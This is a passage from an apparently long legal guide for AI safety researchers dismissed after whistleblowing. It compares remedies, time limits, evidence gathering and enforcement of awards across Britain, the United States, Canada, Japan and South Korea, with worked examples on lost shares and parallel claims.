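A company's whistleblowing policy might protect staff outside the United States where the law doesn't. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI developers that had published one, so most outsiders could not compare them. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic did publicly promise that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, that it would protect them from retaliation, and that it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop them raising safety concerns. The wording referred to staff in general, not to staff in one country.

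California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess catastrophic risks, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The company doesn't have to open the channel to staff in London, though a single channel for everyone is simpler to run. A researcher abroad should check whether the company's policy names her subsidiary, who investigates reports, and whether it commits the company to anything if she is dismissed.

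A whistleblower may be able to enforce her employer's promise not to retaliate. In October 2026 a court in Bengaluru awarded about 37.8 million rupees, roughly £300,000, to a whistleblower whom the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson had dismissed. Thyagarajan reports in *Bengaluru court awards ₹3.78 crore to whistleblower terminated by Willis Towers Watson* that the court treated the company's policy against retaliation as binding, and that paying him for his notice period was not enough alone to excuse the breach. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru, and its staff there could try the same argument.

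A contract claim based on an employer's no-retaliation policy would probably fail in England. Many British employers state that their policies are not part of the contract. Even if a policy is part of the contract, the Supreme Court held in Edwards v Chesterfield Royal Hospital (2011) that an employee can't normally recover damages because her employer broke a contractual disciplinary procedure when dismissing her. A promise not to retaliate is a little different because it concerns the reason for a dismissal and not just the procedure, but an English court would be wary of creating a second unfair dismissal law alongside the statutory one.

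In Britain the policy is more useful as evidence. If it promises an investigation within 30 days and the company dismissed the employee after 10 days without investigating, the tribunal will ask why. The company can also use the policy, citing its training and hotline to show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent a manager's retaliation.

### The £400,000 of shares

The researcher is often better off seeking compensation for her lost shares from the subsidiary than suing the parent that promised them. If her dismissal was unfair, the tribunal can order the subsidiary to compensate her for what she lost as a result, including shares that would have become hers. Compensation has no upper limit when the main reason for the dismissal is a protected disclosure. In this claim, she doesn't need to show that the parent was her employer, and the share agreement's choice of court doesn't matter.

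She won't necessarily get £400,000. Suppose the shares vest evenly over four years, so £100,000 a year. The tribunal might decide that she will need two years to find a job with similar pay, and that there was a 75% chance she would have stayed at the company for that time:

75% × (2 × £100,000) = £150,000

It would deduct any shares that a new employer gave her in those two years. Safety researchers are in demand, so the company would argue for a much shorter period. She would argue that other laboratories avoid hiring whistleblowers.

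The company will probably point to the clause that denies compensation for unvested shares. In Micklefield v SAC Technology (1990), the High Court enforced a similar clause against an employee who had lost his share options, even assuming that his employer had dismissed him wrongfully. But that was a contract claim, and section 203 should defeat the clause in an unfair dismissal claim because the clause would limit a remedy that the Act gives her.

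With only a contract claim and three months' notice, she could ask for at most £25,000 of shares, as in Toronto, and the clause would probably defeat even that. Courts elsewhere can be more generous. *US$4.7 million* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Ontario's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta must pay US$4.7 million to a University of Toronto professor whom Facebook Canada had dismissed.

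She does need the parent as a defendant if it cancels shares that have already vested. Suppose £100,000 of shares became hers in the autumn, and the parent took them back in February because she had gone to the SEC. The dismissal did not cause that loss, so *Wicked Vision* should not bar a claim for it. She could argue that the cancellation was a detriment if she can bring the parent within section 43K and her report was protected. She could also sue for breach of the share agreement. That claim would depend on its terms, and she would need a lawyer who knows the American law that governs the agreement.

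## Filing in time, getting evidence and collecting an award

A worker can lose a strong claim by filing late. If she may have claims in two countries, she has to meet both deadlines, and waiting for a decision in one country doesn't pause the deadline in the other.

### The deadlines

Britain's main time limit, for employment tribunal claims, rose from three months to six on 1 October 2026 under the Employment Rights Act 2025, as Acas confirms. Osborne Clarke says the longer limit applies only if the dismissal or other retaliation happened on or after that date. A researcher who lost her job on 30 September therefore has until 29 December.

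The table shows when each claim expires under the law in force in December 2026, assuming the company tells her on 1 December 2026 that her job ends that day. It does not show whether she has a claim.

| Place | Claim | Time limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Interim relief after a whistleblowing dismissal | 7 days | 8 December 2026 |
| Britain | Unfair dismissal or detriment | 6 months | 31 May 2027 |
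| Ontario | Wrongful dismissal, or a reprisal under the Securities Act | 2 years | 1 December 2028 |
| Quebec | Dismissal without good and sufficient cause | 45 days | 15 January 2027 |
| Japan | Court ruling that the dismissal is void | No fixed limit, but a long delay can defeat the claim | Unpaid wages start to expire after 3 years |
| South Korea | Unfair dismissal, at a labour relations commission | 3 months | 1 March 2027 |
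| South Korea | Protection order for a whistleblower | 1 year | 1 December 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to the Labor Department | 180 days | 30 May 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Dodd-Frank claim in court | Usually 6 years | 1 December 2032 |
| California | Retaliation complaint to the Labor Commissioner | 1 year | 1 December 2027 |
| California | Court claim under section 1102.5, and probably SB 53 | 3 years | 1 December 2029 |

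A notice period separates the British and Sarbanes-Oxley deadlines, which otherwise look almost identical. The time limit for a British unfair dismissal claim starts when the job ends, while the Sarbanes-Oxley limit usually starts when the employer tells her its decision. If the company gave her three months' notice on 1 September, her Sarbanes-Oxley deadline would be 28 February 2027, three months before the British one.

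A British claimant normally has to contact Acas about conciliation before she files. Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase* says these talks can now last up to 12 weeks. They extend the British deadline but not the American one.

If she can't prove that her report was the main reason for her dismissal, she would need an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, which currently requires two years' service and has a limit on compensation. According to Acas, the service requirement falls to six months and the limit disappears on 1 January 2027, so a dismissal on 1 December probably comes too early for her to benefit.

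### Seven days to ask for interim relief

Interim relief keeps a dismissed whistleblower on the payroll until her full hearing. Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance in force since June, says that a tribunal cannot extend the seven-day limit for applying. She can file the unfair dismissal claim without going to Acas first, but the tribunal will reject any other claim on the same form, such as one about her bonus, if she has no Acas certificate.

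If she succeeds and the employer won't take her back, the tribunal orders it to keep paying her while she stays at home. On her salary that is £12,500 a month, which she keeps even if she later loses. The payments could add up to a great deal, since Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief* mentions people waiting four years to win at a full hearing.

Most applications fail. To grant one, the judge must think the claimant has a "pretty good chance of success", which under the guidance means nearer to certainty than to mere probability. The hearing is normally held by video, without witnesses, and lasts no more than three hours. Tribunals in Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications a year, but most of their offices now each receive about 20 a month, often with long arguments written by AI.

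The London researcher might succeed if she has one clear email about the failed tests and a message from a manager saying she has to go because of that email. Every extra dispute makes an order less likely. The colleague who moved to Lisbon would have a poor chance because the company can also dispute whether the British Act covers her.

The deadline may be extended. The government is consulting on whistleblowing law until 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026), and Osborne Clarke reports that one proposal would give whistleblowers 14 days.

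### How waiting for one ruling can lose another claim

Suppose the British subsidiary sends the researcher to San Francisco for a year and dismisses her there on 1 December 2026. She may have claims in both countries. She files in London in January, and the company argues that the British Act doesn't cover someone working in California. The tribunal hears the argument and agrees in September 2027. By then she is more than three months too late to complain to the US Labor Department.

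Filing first in America is no safer for her. The Labor Department might decide in August 2027 that her permanent place of work was London, but her British deadline would have passed on 31 May. A tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to file in time. She would find that hard to show after filing a complaint in America.

Appeals make waiting even riskier because they can take years. Mr Ravat, the accounts manager who worked in Libya, needed almost six years to establish that British law covered him. Mr Daramola's case against Oracle in California went on until 2024, while the deadline for challenging a dismissal in Montreal is 45 days.

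So she should normally file before the earliest deadline wherever she has a reasonable claim, and then ask to pause one of the cases. Filing is free at both a British tribunal and the Labor Department.

### Two cases at once

A British tribunal can stay (pause) a claim while another court decides overlapping questions. American judges have a similar power, though they often let two claims for money continue side by side. The researcher has some control over the American timetable, because she can take her Sarbanes-Oxley claim to a federal court if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days.

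The order of the rulings matters because a party who has lost on an issue in one country may not be allowed to argue it again in the other. The House of Lords accepted in Carl Zeiss v Rayner & Keeler (1966) that a foreign judgment can have this effect in England. The foreign judgment must be final, and the issue and parties must be the same.

The British and American cases will often turn on different issues. For unfair dismissal in Britain, her report must be the main reason for the dismissal. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the report need only have contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If a London tribunal found that the main reason was a quarrel about remote work and her report was a lesser one, she would lose in Britain but have a helpful finding for her American case. If the tribunal found that the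 report played no part, the company would ask the American court to treat the question as settled.

The parties may also differ, because she might sue the subsidiary in London and the parent in San Francisco. The parent will look less convincing claiming the benefit of its subsidiary's victory if it insisted that they were separate companies when she tried to sue it.

There is a similar trap within England. Three months' notice on her salary is worth £37,500, but a tribunal can award no more than £25,000 for breach of contract. In Fraser v HLMAD (2006), the Court of Appeal stopped an employee who had won a capped award from suing for the rest in the High Court, even though he had expressly reserved the right to do so. The researcher should claim her notice pay in the civil courts, where she has six years to file, or recover it as part of her unfair dismissal compensation.

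She can't collect the same loss twice. If the subsidiary has paid her £150,000 for a year's lost salary, an American court should deduct that sum from any award for the same year. She could still ask for losses that the tribunal didn't cover, especially her lawyers' fees, which Sarbanes-Oxley lets a successful employee recover and British tribunals seldom award. She should also read any settlement carefully, because companies usually ask for a release that covers the whole group. A modest payment in London could then end a much larger claim in California.

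### Getting records held in California

The researcher will probably lose access to the company's systems the day she is dismissed. She needs her own reports, the messages about her dismissal and the main test results, but not the whole training record, because she only has to show that she reasonably believed there was a danger. A tribunal is much more likely to order the company to disclose one test and the approval for release than every experiment on the model.

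Tribunals use the civil courts' test for disclosure, as Blake Morgan explains. Each side must hand over the documents it relies on, those that harm its own case, and those that help or harm another party's case. It has to produce only documents it controls, meaning those it holds or has a right to hold, inspect or copy.

A subsidiary does not automatically control its parent's documents. In the leading case, Lonrho v Shell (1980), directors of Shell and BP subsidiaries in southern Africa refused to hand over their companies' records. The House of Lords held that the parents did not have those records in their power, even though they owned the subsidiaries. A subsidiary has even less ability to give its parent orders. However, later cases have found control where one company in practice lets another see its files freely.

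That exception could help AI staff considerably, though no reported case seems to have applied it to them. If London researchers open the parent's test database every day, their employer can hardly say that it has no access to the results. It could more plausibly say so about the minutes of a board meeting in San Francisco, which the London office may never have seen.

A tribunal can also order disclosure from non-parties, but only those in Great Britain. *The Employment Tribunals (Constitution and Rules of Procedure) Regulations* contained this power until January 2025, and the replacement rules largely repeat the old ones under new numbers, according to Hill Dickinson's *Employment Tribunals*. The tribunal could order disclosure from a British firm that had tested the model, but not from the Californian parent unless she had made it a defendant.

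She can also ask the subsidiary for the personal data it holds about her. The request is free, and the company normally has a month to reply. She may receive the emails in which managers discussed her, but not test results.

### Asking an American court for help

Section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code lets an American federal court order someone in its district to produce documents or testify for a case abroad. An English judge called it "well-known and well-used" in *BHP v PGMBM* (2025), in which the mining company BHP wanted an opponent to withdraw such a request. The researcher would apply to the federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco. She can apply because, as the claimant in London, she is an "interested person".

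An employment tribunal should count as a "foreign tribunal" under section 1782 because the state created it. The US Supreme Court ruled in ZF Automotive v Luxshare (2022) that a private arbitration does not count, so if an arbitrator hears her dispute about shares, she can't use section 1782 to get evidence for it.

Meeting these conditions allows the judge to help but does not require it. The leading case is Intel v AMD (2004). AMD had complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was breaking competition law, and it wanted Intel's documents to support the complaint, as Silberman recounts. The Supreme Court held that the documents did not have to be obtainable under the foreign body's own rules. It gave judges four factors to weigh:

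- whether the person who has the evidence is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign tribunal can then order disclosure itself
- what kind of tribunal it is, and whether it would welcome American help
- whether the request is an attempt to get around the foreign country's limits on gathering evidence
- whether the request is unduly intrusive or burdensome

AMD won the argument about what the statute allows, but the Californian judge then used these factors to refuse its request.

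The researcher's request is stronger if she has not sued the parent in London, because the tribunal then can't order the company to disclose anything. According to Solicitors Journal's *Using US discovery to support English litigation*, she does not have to try every British route first, but an American court is unlikely to help if a British one has already refused the same documents. The article adds that opponents most often object to the burden of producing documents, which is another reason to ask for a few named records. The judge can limit who sees sensitive material, such as source code.

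English courts rarely stop a party from using section 1782. Collins (2024), a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, traces their caution to a case involving the South Carolina Insurance Company and finds that they have intervened when a request was an abuse of process.

Employers can use the section as well. In *In re Ex Parte Application of Prime Limited* (2021), a firm with a case in London's High Court applied to the US District Court for the Northern District of California after finding two reviews of it on Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers anonymously. One review accused the firm of malpractice. A British case could therefore lead to the identification of a whistleblower who posts anonymously on an American website.

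### Witnesses who are abroad

A witness in San Francisco can testify to a London tribunal by video, but some countries object to foreign courts taking evidence on their territory. Since a 2021 ruling in an immigration case, British tribunals have needed to know that the witness's country does not object, and a Foreign Office unit makes these enquiries. The United States generally lets willing witnesses give evidence to foreign courts from its territory. The requirement also applies to claimants, so someone who has moved to Lisbon should raise it months before her hearing. She doesn't need permission to send a written statement.

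A British tribunal can't force a manager in California to appear. If he refuses, the researcher can ask a US federal court to order his testimony under section 1782, then give the transcript to the tribunal. If the company keeps him away, the tribunal may also infer that he had no good explanation for dismissing her.

### Collecting the money

She should try to collect from the subsidiary first. If it doesn't pay, she can enforce the award in England and Wales through the county court without proving her case again. A subsidiary with hundreds of staff should be able to pay, but a new one with six employees and a rented office might not. She can check its published accounts for some warning of this.

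She has to go to California only if the award is against the parent, for example because it cancelled shares that were already hers. Under California's statute on foreign money judgments, a court "shall recognize" a qualifying judgment unless a listed exception applies, such as an unfair legal system or a foreign court that lacked jurisdiction, as Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) shows. If the parent voluntarily defended the claim on its merits in London, it can't object that the tribunal's jurisdiction fell short of Californian standards, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717*. A parent that ignored the tribunal would have more grounds to object.

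The statute covers judgments of a "court", and the parent might argue that an employment tribunal isn't one. That argument should fail, because English judges treat tribunals as courts for some purposes, including contempt. The closest Californian case, *Plata v. Darbun Enterprises* (California Court of Appeal, 2014), also favours her. Eighteen workers at a Mexican company had won an award from a labour board in Tijuana against Darbun, which was partly responsible for their wages. Darbun objected only that the award was a penalty, so the judges did not have to decide whether the board was a court.

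The penalty objection partly succeeded, because California does not enforce foreign fines or penalties under this statute. The judges thought the severance, holiday pay and bonuses the board had awarded could be compensation. But they held that the board's order for Darbun to pay daily wages until it settled the debt was a penalty. Those wages had helped bring the total to about $4.2 million by 2011. The judges did not publish the decision as a precedent, and Letters Blogatory, a blog on international litigation, doubted that the daily wages were as obviously a penalty as the judges thought.

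A British award for lost salary and shares is plainly compensation. Awards from the other countries could be harder to collect in California. The judges in Plata noted that Californian courts have treated double damages as penalties, so half of an Ontario award like Mr McPherson's might be uncollectable there. A parent company could compare a Japanese order for wages throughout a long dispute to the daily wages in Plata. The employee would answer that in Japan she was still employed and the wages were simply her pay.

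California courts do recognize ordinary Canadian awards. In 2025 an appeal court considered a judge's recognition of a Canadian judgment for $1,089,010.16 against the film company Wiseau Studio. California Attorney's Fees' *Judgment Enforcement* reports that the court treated the legal fees in that judgment as compensation. A claimant has at most ten years to apply for recognition, or less if the judgment expires sooner in the country that issued it, under a provision that the California Supreme Court quoted in a case about a Qatari judgment.

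No treaty seems to help her with this yet. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), took effect for the United Kingdom on 1 July 2025. The United States signed it in March 2022, but signing alone does not bind the country, and the HCCH status table showed no American ratification as of May 2025. Canada, Japan and South Korea were not in the table.

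If the United States ratified the treaty next year, that would not help a claim filed now, because the treaty must bind both countries when the case begins. The treaty already applies in the European Union, so a British award could be enforceable against a group company in Dublin. The defendant must still have one of the connections with Britain that the treaty lists, such as being based there or having defended the case without contesting jurisdiction.

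### Getting the job back

An order to reinstate someone is much harder to enforce abroad than an award of money. California's statute on foreign judgments applies only to the part of a judgment that grants or refuses a sum of money. A judge there could enforce the rest out of respect for the foreign court, but wouldn't have to. English courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if it is for a fixed sum, and the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 stops them enforcing multiplied damages, which could include Dodd-Frank's double back pay.

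This matters less than it might seem because the researcher's employer is the subsidiary in the country where she worked. But a British tribunal can't force the subsidiary to let her back into the office. If the subsidiary disobeys a reinstatement order, the tribunal awards more money. A South Korean commission can impose repeated financial penalties, and a Japanese employee whose dismissal is void can keep claiming her wages. Neither remedy can make the parent in San Francisco restore her access to its models, and without that access a safety researcher can't do much of her work, even if she is paid.
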